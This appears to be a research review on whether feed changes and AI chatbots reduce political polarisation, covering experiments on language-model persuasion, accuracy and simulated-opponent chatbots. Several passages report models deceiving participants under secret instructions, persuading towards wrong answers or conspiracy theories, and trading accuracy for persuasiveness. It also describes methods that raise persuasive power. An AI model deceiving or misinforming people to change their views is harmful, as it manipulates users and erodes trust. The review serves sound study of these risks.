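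The idea that hostile posts make people hostile can also explain some of the disappointing results. Facebook users who saw a third fewer posts from their own side still saw almost as much incivility, which fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of their feeds. The bot in the Twitter experiment supplied daily posts from the other side's politicians and campaigners. The chronological feed is harder to explain because it reduced uncivil content on Facebook without reducing affective polarisation, although incivility may have been too rare to begin with for a reduction to matter.

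The effects of conflict and isolation are hard to separate because much of the hostility in a person's feed comes from their own side. When a Democrat reads another Democrat's furious post about Republicans, the post is both like-minded and hostile, so removing it makes the feed less one-sided and less angry. An experiment would have to vary the poster's side and tone independently, showing each group either civil or hostile posts from either their own side or their opponents. None of the five experiments did this.

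### Whether affective polarisation harms democracy

Researchers disagree about how much democracy would gain if a change to feeds reduced hostility. Stray and colleagues write that disagreement is a normal part of democracy, but that strong hostility between parties increases intolerance, reduces social trust and makes compromise difficult. They add that it weakens support for democratic norms and can lead to political violence. For instance, a voter who detests the other party might forgive her own party's candidate for ignoring a court ruling because the other candidate seems worse.

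In 2023 David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood challenged this reasoning. In their experiments, reducing affective polarisation did not make people more supportive of democratic norms or more willing to hold their own party's politicians to account. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence linking affective polarisation to support for undemocratic norms or violence. Their own trial reduced affective polarisation slightly and had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence, but the reduction was only 0.03 SD, so any resulting change in support for violence would be hard to detect.

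One could reply to Broockman and colleagues that a short experiment changes individuals' feelings, whereas the feared damage would build up over years as politicians learn what hostile voters will tolerate. An experiment on individuals cannot rule that out. Still, a project that hopes to protect democracy should measure support for democratic norms directly, because a warmer thermometer score does not guarantee that support. Less hostility may also be worthwhile for its own sake, for example among relatives or colleagues who vote differently.

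### What this means for an AI that only adds opposing views

Suppose an AI agent on a forum adds a summary of the other side's arguments to every political thread. Levy's result suggests that members might become less hostile by a few hundredths of a standard deviation, if the summaries resemble ordinary news and members are free to skip them. The Facebook experiments suggest that the effect could also be too small to detect.

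The agent's tone and choice of sources would probably matter more than the number of posts. If it repeated what the other side's politicians said, it would resemble the Twitter bot and might push some members further from the views it presented. It could instead state an opposing argument without insults and explain why someone might hold it. If Levy is right that people warmed to the other party because they understood its reasons, this design is more promising. But none of these experiments tested text written by an AI, which readers may trust more or less than a news outlet.

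Making the posts optional lowers the risk of a backfire effect, but the people with the most to gain may avoid them. In *Breaking the Bubble*, Blattner and Rasocha (2025) found that the most hostile partisans in Brazil avoided conversations with the other side. Ranking algorithms could reduce exposure further. In Levy's experiment, Facebook users who subscribed to opposing outlets saw fewer posts from those outlets than users who subscribed to friendly outlets saw from theirs. People also seemed to use Facebook less after he offered them opposing outlets, which would give a platform a commercial reason to hide such posts.

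Adding opposing views also leaves the forum's existing insults in place, so if conflict is the main cause of hostility, the agent would be addressing the wrong problem.

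## How strongly language models persuade, and by what means

A conversation with a language model shifts people's opinions more, at least for a while, than changing what they see in a feed, which has hardly any effect. In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement, discuss it with a model that researchers have instructed to argue for one side, and then rate their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and a control group's. Because researchers pay people to take part, these experiments measure the effect of a conversation but not whether people would choose to have one.

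### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. In three experiments (N = 76,977), UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. These ranged from small models that can run on a laptop to some of the most advanced models of early 2025, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

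The average conversation moved agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial effect.

Conversation also persuaded people more than a 200-word message did, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, or about three or four points. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message in the United States, and Walter's fixed text did about as well as his chatbot. These results may not conflict, since a smaller trial can easily miss a difference of three points.

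Conversations can also change how people feel about candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, in which people were randomly assigned to talk with a model that advocated one of the two leading candidates. The US part had more than 2,300 participants, who first rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, according to Science in Poland. The conversations shifted preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. They strengthened existing support for a candidate but seemed to have more effect on opponents, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that part of the effect lasted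 for more than a month. The conversations had these effects even though participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

That comparison with advertisements used figures from earlier studies with different participants and settings. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots and an advertisement directly. Their two experiments had 19,145 US participants and covered seven models from 2025. In the first, some participants watched the advertisement, a 30-to-60-second video in which an advocate argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the proposal with a chatbot, and a placebo group watched a nonpolitical video. The advertisement raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 13.5 percentage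 points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

The team's comparison on a second issue, the minimum wage, is weaker evidence. A technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers took its effect from an earlier study and adjusted for differences between the samples. This gave 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots.

The effects look larger than those in the UK experiments, but they are measured differently. Chen and colleagues counted how many people ended up in favour. Someone who moves one step on their five-point scale, from neutral to mild agreement, adds one person to that count but would move only about 25 points on a 100-point scale. People also gave the chatbots more attention than the advertisement. The median conversation had seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words.

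### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues independently varied several possible sources of persuasive power. One was model size, measured by the computing power used in initial training. Another was post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. They tried two kinds of post-training designed for persuasion. In the first, fine-tuning, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. In the second, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, called a reward model, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

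The researchers also tested personalisation by giving some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons. Some versions also used details such as age, gender and party. The researchers then gave the models one of eight instructions on how to argue. The basic one was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to use stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or give plenty of facts and evidence.

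| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power | +1.6 | Higher in larger models, if post-training was the same |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open-source models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning of open-source models on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
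| Instruction to use facts instead of the basic instruction | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o, compared with other instructions |
| Personalisation | +0.4 | – |

Among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were more persuasive. Size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness for the most advanced models, which companies had trained further by their own methods. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger, moved them by 10.5 and 9.1. The two versions of GPT-4o tested are thought to be the same size, yet their effects differed by more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

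Post-training could also make a weak model more persuasive. The reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-source model, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. A campaign, a small charity or a foreign government would not need the largest models to persuade people.

The small effect of personalisation weakens both Walter's argument that chatbots can depolarise people by tailoring arguments to them and the common fear of political messages aimed at individual weaknesses. But a model without personal data can still respond to whatever the user types, and in the experiments, knowing more about someone in advance made models only slightly more persuasive.

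The models in the study by Chen and colleagues also differed in persuasiveness, with Claude ranking first and Grok last in both experiments. On the minimum wage in the second experiment, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of people on its side by 16.7 percentage points and Grok 4 by 10.7.

### Facts, accurate and inaccurate

Language models seem to persuade mainly with facts. In the UK experiments, they were most persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence. They were less persuasive than under the basic instruction when told to appeal to moral values or to use deep canvassing, a technique for drawing out people's own experiences. Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in some 91,000 conversations. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive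 effects between conditions.

The experiments by Lin and colleagues also suggested that facts help models persuade, partly because models forbidden to use facts were less persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at arguing in general. Their own first experiment used the same instruction as the UK team, and neither of their two experiments found an overall benefit. In the second, the instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect slightly, from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive. Those in which the chatbot suggested an action, such as signing a petition, were much more persuasive, and those in which it rebutted the user were less so. These patterns do not establish what changed people's minds, because a chatbot may suggest a petition when the user already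 seems convinced and argue back when the user resists.

In the UK experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more errors. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would raise the effect to 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. The model would make about 22 claims per conversation, and about 30% of them would be inaccurate.

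The errors themselves do not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one large model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy may instead be a by-product of making many claims quickly, presumably because a model runs out of well-established facts. If so, a persuasive model does not have to be unreliable. Fine-tuning made models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

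Instructing models to be truthful is not enough to prevent false claims. The models in the election experiments had such instructions but still made false claims, and did so more often for one candidate than the other. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". If a project is meant to earn the trust of both parties, unequal errors are worse than the same number spread evenly.

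Research on conspiracy theories shows that models can persuade people of both truths and falsehoods. This work began in 2024, when Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories, including those about faked moon landings and vaccines, and that the reduction lasted through two months of follow-up. The result was encouraging because it suggested that evidence can persuade people who many think cannot be reasoned with. Another team later found that models could weaken such beliefs just by having people reflect on how uncertain they were. But in 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

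Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared truthful and deceptive persuasion in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned money for correct answers. Some of them chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, who had been secretly instructed to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. When Claude argued for the right answer, people chose it 89% of the time, compared with 85% for human persuaders. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% for human persuaders. Most people still resisted the wrong answers, but Claude's lead over the human persuaders was larger when it was deceiving people.

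### Whether AI persuades better than people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The estimate was 0.02 SD in AI's favour, and the data were compatible with anything from a human advantage of 0.05 SD to an AI advantage of 0.09 SD. Results varied a good deal between studies.

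A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found a clear advantage for AI. UK participants discussed one of ten policy issues by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Most of the human persuaders competed for large cash prizes, and the debaters chose the issues.

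| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues known a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

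During the coaching, debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's views, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They made about 50% more claims than before, but the improvement in their persuasiveness could be due to chance. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. The AI's style did not explain its lead in these later experiments, where it used fewer emphatic words than its human rivals. Liu and colleagues had earlier suggested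 that Claude beat people by expressing more conviction.

The set-up probably exaggerated the AI's advantage somewhat. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as they could in an ordinary chat. They were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and a friend or a trusted local figure might do better. But the AI's advantage extended to behaviour. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

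Most of the change in opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be due to chance.

The meta-analysis and the later experiments differ in three ways that help explain their results. The most obvious is that the later experiments tested newer models. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025, and the studies they included used models from GPT-3 to early versions of Claude. The best evidence that newer models persuade better comes from two similar studies on immigration. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than a video of a human advocate, immediately or five weeks later. The 2025 models that Chen and colleagues tested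 in much the same way did better than the video.

Format matters because AI gains most when it can write at length and respond. Seven of the twelve comparisons in the meta-analysis used a single message, often under 200 words, which leaves little room for either. Hölbling and colleagues found some evidence that AI did better in interactive formats after controlling for topic and model. But that analysis is unreliable because it fitted several factors to only twelve results and implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4 models.

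The result also depends on whom the model is compared with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet only tied with a video about immigration, but the same version beat live human persuaders in the quiz by Liu and colleagues. An advocate in a polished video has a prepared case, while a person typing in a chat has to improvise. The two studies also measured different outcomes, since one tested changes in political opinion and the other changes in quiz answers. But weak opponents cannot explain the AI advantage in 2026, because debating champions and professional canvassers are harder to beat than most of the comparators in earlier studies. Current models are therefore probably more persuasive than most people in long text conversations with strangers. There is much less evidence about short posts, speech or people who know each other.

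### What this means for depolarisation

Whether persuasion brings two sides closer on an issue depends on who hears which arguments. Suppose supporters of stricter border controls average 70 on a 100-point scale and opponents average 30. A chatbot that argues for stricter controls to everyone might move opponents by 15 points and supporters by only 5, since they mostly agree already. The averages would then be 75 and 45, so the gap would shrink from 40 points to 30, although the public overall would have moved towards stricter controls. From the same starting points, the gap would grow to 50 if each group heard only its own side's arguments and moved 5 points further out, or shrink to 10 if each heard the other side's arguments and moved 15 points towards that side.

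The second experiment by Chen and colleagues, which measured opinions but not hostility, resembled the last case because each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Depending on the model, chatbots that argued for a policy won over 17 to 26 percentage points of its opponents, while those that argued against it won over 8 to 12 points of its supporters. In both debates, the move towards the Democratic position was larger. This may reflect the issues or the participants rather than a bias in the models. Even so, a depolarising chatbot with such results would bring the parties closer mainly by moving Republicans, who could reasonably object, and its operator would need to report effects for each party separately.

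Accuracy is a further reason for caution. A campaign may accept false claims if they help it win, but a public service does harm if it misinforms people to bring them together. Users cannot be expected to catch the errors. In the experiments with expert persuaders, people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

Errors may also matter more in a community than in a single paid conversation. In the quiz, Claude's influence declined over repeated questions, perhaps because people discovered that some of its advice was bad. Members of a forum would interact with the same AI agent for months. One false statistic would confirm the distrust of members who already expect outsiders to mislead them, like the listeners in Nguyen's example.

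Models might be made more accurate without losing much persuasiveness. In the UK experiments, models given the basic instruction still moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for models told to use facts. A forum agent also does not have to reply within a second, so it could check each claim against a source before posting and leave out any it could not confirm. It would then probably make fewer claims and have a smaller effect on opinions.

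## Whether conversations with chatbots reduce hostility or only change opinions

Researchers have tested chatbots that argue against people's positions and chatbots that speak as a member of a political party and explain what its members think. Chatbots that argue usually moderate people's opinions, but whether they also reduce hostility seems to depend on how they argue. Chatbots that speak as a member of the other party can reduce hostility without changing opinions on the issue, although most of that reduction disappears within weeks.

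### Chatbots that argue for moderation

In December 2024, Walter asked 811 US adults how much support the next US administration should give Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (whatever it takes to win). He left out anyone who chose the midpoint, which meant keeping support at its current level. Participants then chatted with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. Walter randomly assigned some of them to a version that was instructed to move them to the midpoint and given fact-checked arguments for that position. The control version discussed the war without trying to change their minds.

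The persuading chatbot moved people 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the control chatbot did, an effect of about 0.42 SD. Most participants in both groups kept their original answer, so the average reflects larger moves by a minority. With the persuading chatbot, the distance between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58. It did not change in the control group, which suggests that the control chatbot did not harden people's opinions, even though it was instructed to make them feel validated. About a month later, Walter surveyed 70% of the participants again, under a different name so that they would not connect the two surveys, and still found an effect on opinions.

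After talking with the chatbot that tried to persuade them, participants felt no warmer towards people with a very different opinion on Ukraine than the control group did, and were no more likely to think that such people shared their moral values. But they did report understanding those people better. It seems that people can follow their opponents' reasoning, and even accept part of it, without liking them more.

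Walter's second experiment (N=838) compared the chatbot with human persuaders and a page of text in discussing whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. Each human persuader held the opposite view from their partner and earned a $1 bonus for changing that person's opinion. All three treatments drew on the same arguments. People's opinions moved towards the midpoint after they talked with the chatbot or read the text. The movement after talking with a human was smaller and could be due to chance, as could the differences between the treatments. The experiment had no group without persuasion, so some of the movement might have happened anyway.

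Again the chatbot had little effect on feelings towards opponents. Participants' ratings of how far their opponents shared their moral values rose by 2.9 points out of 100, but the rise in their warmth towards opponents could be due to chance. When participants could share $1 with someone who held the opposite view, they gave between 20 and 25 cents on average, whichever treatment they had received. The human persuaders moved slightly towards the midpoint in their own opinions, but they said they understood the other side less than before and felt slightly colder towards it.

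Argyle and colleagues found a similar separation in two experiments with 3,681 US participants. GPT-4 argued against each person's position on immigration, or on the place of teachers' personal political views in the classroom, in either a single message or a six-turn conversation. In most conditions, opinions moved by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Participants also rated whether people on the other side were reasonable and deserved respect. On immigration, no version clearly improved these ratings. On education, only the conversations did, but in many of them the model had argued for tolerance of diversity, so they were partly about how to treat people who differ.

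The study's design may help explain the weak effect on respect. Argyle and colleagues left explicit references to political groups out of the messages because these references can make people resist an argument. A Democrat could therefore read a good case for stricter border controls without learning anything about the Republicans who support them.

A chatbot can also moderate people's positions without supplying arguments of its own. The Stanford working paper *Beyond argumentation* covers two experiments, with 5,000 participants, in which a chatbot used Socratic questions to make people explain the reasons for their positions. Among people with extreme positions, those the chatbot questioned moderated more than those whose AI only corrected their grammar. In the second experiment, which covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, they also donated more across party lines and endorsed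 fewer extreme comments. The donations suggest an effect on how people treat the other side, although some people may have donated because they had come to agree with the cause. Only some of the effects lasted a month.

### The tone of the argument

Tone may explain some of the difference in results between chatbots that argue with people. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel varied a chatbot's tone but not its aim. In two experiments with 1,035 US adults, GPT-4o-mini argued against the most extreme position each participant held on four issues, including gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. One version was blunt and avoided concessions. Another hedged its claims, acknowledged the participant's points and ended each message with a question, to appear attentive. A control group chatted with the AI about firefighters.

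Across both experiments combined, the blunt and listening chatbots moderated opinions almost equally, by 0.28 and 0.27 SD compared with the control group, though in the first experiment alone the differences could be due to chance. Participants also used a feeling thermometer to rate people who disagreed with them about the issue. The listening chatbot left participants 0.23 SD warmer towards these opponents than the control group was, and 0.55 SD warmer than the blunt chatbot did. The blunt chatbot therefore seems to have made people colder towards their opponents while moderating their opinions. The evidence for harm is mixed, however, because the blunt chatbot did about as well as the control chat about firefighters on a second measure, which asked whether opponents had traits such as selfishness or intelligence.

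Participants who talked with the listening chatbot were also 0.29 SD more willing to talk with a human who disagreed with them than those who talked with the blunt one, and they wrote more considerately during the chat. They did not write more considerately when later asked to answer another participant's opinion on a different topic. Hruschka and Appel measured these outcomes right after the chat, so their study does not show how long these effects last.

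The first experiment also included a polite chatbot that asked no questions. It left people warmer than the blunt one did, but not clearly warmer than the control group. Politeness may keep an argument from making people colder, while questions make them warmer, but the experiment was too small to separate these effects.

Tone made less difference in a study of debate formats. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, recruited 527 US partisans, most of whom argued with GPT-5.1 about a topic such as postal voting. Some defended their own view and others argued against it. The chatbot either tried to win a debate or looked for common ground in a discussion. Among people who defended their own view, the difference between their ratings of those who agreed with them and those who disagreed fell by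 0.34 SD after a debate and 0.27 SD after a discussion. Even the debating chatbot finished by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments, so it may have seemed less dismissive than the blunt chatbot in the other study.

Playing devil's advocate reduced hostility by 0.21 SD less than defending one's own view. Zhu and colleagues had expected it to work better, as it has in classroom debates. A devil's advocate has to produce the opposing arguments herself while the chatbot defends what she already believes, so she may come away more convinced that her side is right. A cooperative tone did help in this condition, perhaps because the chatbot then argued less forcefully against the arguments she was trying to take seriously.

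It is less clear that the chatbot was necessary. Defending one's own view to the AI reduced hostility by 0.33 SD more than writing an essay alone, but only 58 people wrote essays of either kind, and the difference could be due to chance. Support for democratic norms was also lower after the AI conversations than after the essays, although many participants had started at the top of that scale and could not go higher. When Zhu and colleagues invited people back two weeks later, the reduction in hostility had disappeared. But this time they asked about opponents on a new issue, so hostility towards the original opponents may still have been somewhat lower.

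### Changing the chatbot's party and opinion separately

A person's party usually indicates their opinion, and vice versa, so if a Republican dislikes talking with a Democrat about guns, it is hard to tell whether she is reacting to the party or to the disagreement. Kim and colleagues used a chatbot to separate the two reactions.

In September 2025, the study's 1,983 participants each chose a political issue and wrote down their position. GPT-4.1 then replied as a Democrat or a Republican, and either agreed or disagreed with them. This 2×2 design produced four kinds of conversation, each lasting up to four exchanges. The researchers used the agreeing ally (a chatbot that shared both the participant's party and opinion) as the baseline, since most political conversations are with someone like this. The table shows how the other three groups differed from the baseline, in points on 100-point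 scales.

| Chatbot | Thermometer gap | In-party warmth | Out-party warmth | Perceived issue polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent who agreed | −5.3 | −1.0 | +4.3 | −9.6 |
| Ally who disagreed | −3.1 | −2.3 | +0.8 | −4.6 |
| Opponent who disagreed | −3.0 | −0.7 | +2.3 | No clear change |

(The +0.8 and the −0.7 follow from the other figures by subtraction.)

The disagreeing ally narrowed the gap mostly by making people feel less warmly towards their own party. Participants who talked with it learned that their party was less united than they had thought, and placed its members 5.4 points further from their own position. An opponent who disagreed narrowed the gap almost as much, but mainly by making people feel more warmly towards the other party.

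The conversations changed how participants saw other people. After talking with an opponent who agreed with them, for example, participants placed the other party 11.3 points closer to their own position than the baseline group did. None of the conversations made participants' own positions clearly more or less extreme.

The agreeing ally is an awkward baseline because it may have widened the gap by praising the participant's side. If so, the other chatbot reduced hostility by less than 5.3 points. The comparison is still useful for anyone choosing between a chatbot that flatters partisans and one that does not, but it cannot predict the effect of giving a chatbot to people who had none.

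The agreeing opponent narrowed the gap among both Democrats and Republicans and across topics, but the disagreeing ally had a clear effect only among Democrats and on topics other than the economy.

At least four weeks later, 82% of the participants answered another survey, and the differences in warmth were no longer detectable. The only clear remaining effect was that people who had talked with a disagreeing ally still felt 3.9 points further from their own party's position. Participants had enjoyed the agreeing ally most. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.28 points lower with the agreeing opponent and 0.80 points lower with the disagreeing ally. A company that chooses its chatbot's behaviour by user ratings would therefore tend to select the version that does least to reduce polarisation.

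### Five studies of talking with a simulated opponent

Lira Luttges and colleagues ran five studies with a total of 3,960 US partisans. The first tested whether people would rather talk with a simulated opponent than a real one. The researchers offered 608 people a series of choices between talking about immigration for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for some number of minutes. They adjusted the time after each choice until the two options seemed equally unpleasant, and participants had to carry out their final choice. On average, participants would accept up to 9.65 minutes of reflecting on death to avoid talking with a human opponent, and up to 5.06 minutes to avoid talking with a chatbot.

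In the second study, 500 Democrats and Republicans spent ten minutes learning from a chatbot what the other party thinks about environmental policy. Afterwards, their guesses about the other party's views were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and they felt warmer towards it. Democrats, who had more to correct, improved more on both measures. People whose guesses improved most also tended to warm most to the other party. This fits the idea that learning the truth about opponents reduces hostility, but the study had no control group, and attentive participants might have done better on both measures for other reasons.

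The chatbots were more extreme than the people they represented, yet users' guesses improved. When the researchers gave the chatbots the same survey on environmentally friendly consumption as the human participants, the simulated Republican scored 3.08, compared with 3.73 for real Republicans. The simulated Democrat scored 4.58, compared with 4.15 for real Democrats.

This is possible because a user only needs a guide who is less wrong than she is. Suppose that she moves a share *w* of the way from her own guess to the chatbot's position. If guesses that are too low count as negative errors, then:

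new error = (1 − *w*) × her old error + *w* × the chatbot's error

A hypothetical Democrat guesses that the average Republican scores 2.3, which is 1.43 too low. The chatbot's estimate is 3.08, which is 0.65 too low. If she moves halfway to the chatbot's estimate, her new guess is 2.69 and her error shrinks to 1.04. Any move toward that estimate makes her more accurate, because it lies between her original guess and the truth.

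A Republican who guessed 4.1 for Democrats would be almost exactly right, but the chatbot's position is 0.43 too high. If he moved halfway towards it, his error would grow from 0.05 to 0.19. Republicans' guesses still improved on average, though less than Democrats'. The chatbot could mislead the best-informed users while helping most others, so basing its positions on survey data would make sense, as Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest.

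The third study used the cats-and-dogs and Space Invaders groups to rule out chatting and entertainment as causes of the warmth. The fourth tested behaviour by having 1,069 Democrats and Republicans talk for five minutes with either a simulated opponent or the cats-and-dogs chatbot, then choose between a three-minute conversation with a real opponent and three minutes of reflecting on death. The conversation was chosen by 61% of the cats-and-dogs group and 67% of the simulated-opponent group, and the data are compatible with an increase of roughly 1 to 12 percentage points. Participants had to do whichever they chose, so the result is harder to dismiss as an attempt to please the researchers than a warmer rating would be. It also addresses the worry that people might use chatbots as a substitute for meeting opponents, since talking with a simulated opponent made participants slightly more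 willing to meet a real one.

The last study measured how long the warmth lasts. Among 1,104 Democrats, five minutes with a simulated Republican raised warmth by 9.75 points compared with the cats-and-dogs chat. A week later, the difference among those who returned was 1.03 points and could be due to chance. An unplanned analysis that pooled this follow-up with one from the third study found a remaining effect of 0.12 SD, mostly among the more extreme partisans. If this result holds up, the strongest partisans keep more of the effect than others do, but still only a small part of it.

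### Comparison with human conversations

Conversations between people can warm partisans about as much as conversations with chatbots. In Santoro and Broockman's first study, people who knew they were discussing a perfect day with someone from the other party ended up 9 points warmer towards that party's voters than people who had the same conversation without knowing their partner's party. They felt no cooler towards their own party. The effect was gone after three months. The conversations also had no clear effect on outcomes that matter for democracy, such as willingness to vote against a candidate from one's own party who violates democratic norms.

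In the second study, some pairs instead discussed what they liked about their own party or disliked about the other. Neither conversation had a clear effect on warmth. Lira Luttges and colleagues contrast this finding with their own results.

The difference in results may be due more to the task than to the partner. Santoro and Broockman asked people to praise their own party or criticise their partner's, whereas Lira Luttges and colleagues asked people to find out what the other side thinks. People warm to a partner more easily when asking about the partner's views than when defending their own. The study with human partners was also small, with 338 people in four groups, so it could have missed a modest effect.

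Political conversations between people can also reduce polarisation. *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform* (Combs, Tierney et al., 2023) invited partisans to test a new app that paired them anonymously with a member of the other party. The pairs discussed immigration or gun control by text over a week. Several days later, a seemingly unrelated survey measured their opinions and feelings. Among people who took up the invitation and completed at least ten exchanges, the conversation reduced a combined index of issue and affective polarisation by 0.22 SD compared with writing an essay on the same topic. Issue polarisation alone fell by 0.19 SD, while the 0.14 SD fall in affective polarisation could be due to chance.

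These conversations were anonymous and written, like most conversations with chatbots, so participants may have felt less pressure than on a video call, even though a real person was reading. The results therefore don't show how much an AI adds beyond the privacy of a text chat. Walter's second experiment directly compared written conversations with humans and with an AI, but his human persuaders were trying to win a bonus, which may have made their conversations worse.

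### Why the conversations might reduce hostility

Persuasion seems to explain only a small part of the effect. Zhu and colleagues estimated that changes in opinion could account for 15% of the extra reduction in hostility among people who defended their own view. The estimate relies on correlations, but the experiment by Kim and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since hostility fell without any clear change in opinions. Earlier research by Argyle and colleagues also found that AI help during political conversations could increase respect for opponents without bringing people closer on the issue. A trial that measures only opinions could therefore miss a treatment that reduces hostility, or count a chatbot as successful when it changes opinions but leaves hostility as it was.

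Information about the other side is a more likely explanation. Lira Luttges and colleagues had a language model rate 4,012 of their conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. The simulated opponents averaged 2.83 for contradicting stereotypes of their party, and the cats-and-dogs chatbot averaged 1.33. Differences in friendliness and empathy were smaller and less consistent. The researchers conclude that their chatbots worked mainly by informing people, whereas contact between humans is thought to work mainly by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy.

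However, the comparison was bound to favour information, because a chatbot that talks about cats can be as friendly as any other but has few opportunities to contradict a stereotype about Republicans. The ratings show how the conversations differed, but they don't show which difference warmed people. Participants' own ratings help only slightly more. Those who found the chatbot informative warmed more, and the link with perceived empathy was weaker, but the difference between the two links could be due to chance.

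The kind of information probably matters. In Walter's experiments, people who reported learning something new moved further towards the midpoint, especially if they trusted the source, but they hardly warmed to their opponents. They learned about Ukraine and immigration from his chatbot, whereas people learned about each other from the simulated opponents. A fact about the costs of military aid can change people's views of the policy without correcting their belief that everyone on the other side is an extremist.

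Kim and colleagues emphasise surprise. People expect opponents to disagree with them and allies to agree, so an ordinary exchange confirms what they already think. When an opponent agrees, they have to judge the person rather than the party label. This would explain why the agreeing opponent had the largest effect. But an agreeing opponent is also pleasant to talk to and provides information about the other party, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these from the effect of surprise.

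The disagreeing opponent is a problem for this explanation because it behaved as people would expect and still warmed them to the other party. Kim and colleagues note that the effect disappeared when they excluded participants who had misread the chatbot's stance, and suspect that its polite tone was responsible. But a polite opponent may also surprise people. If any good quality in an opponent counts as a surprise, the theory can explain almost every success, and it is hard to say what result would count against it.

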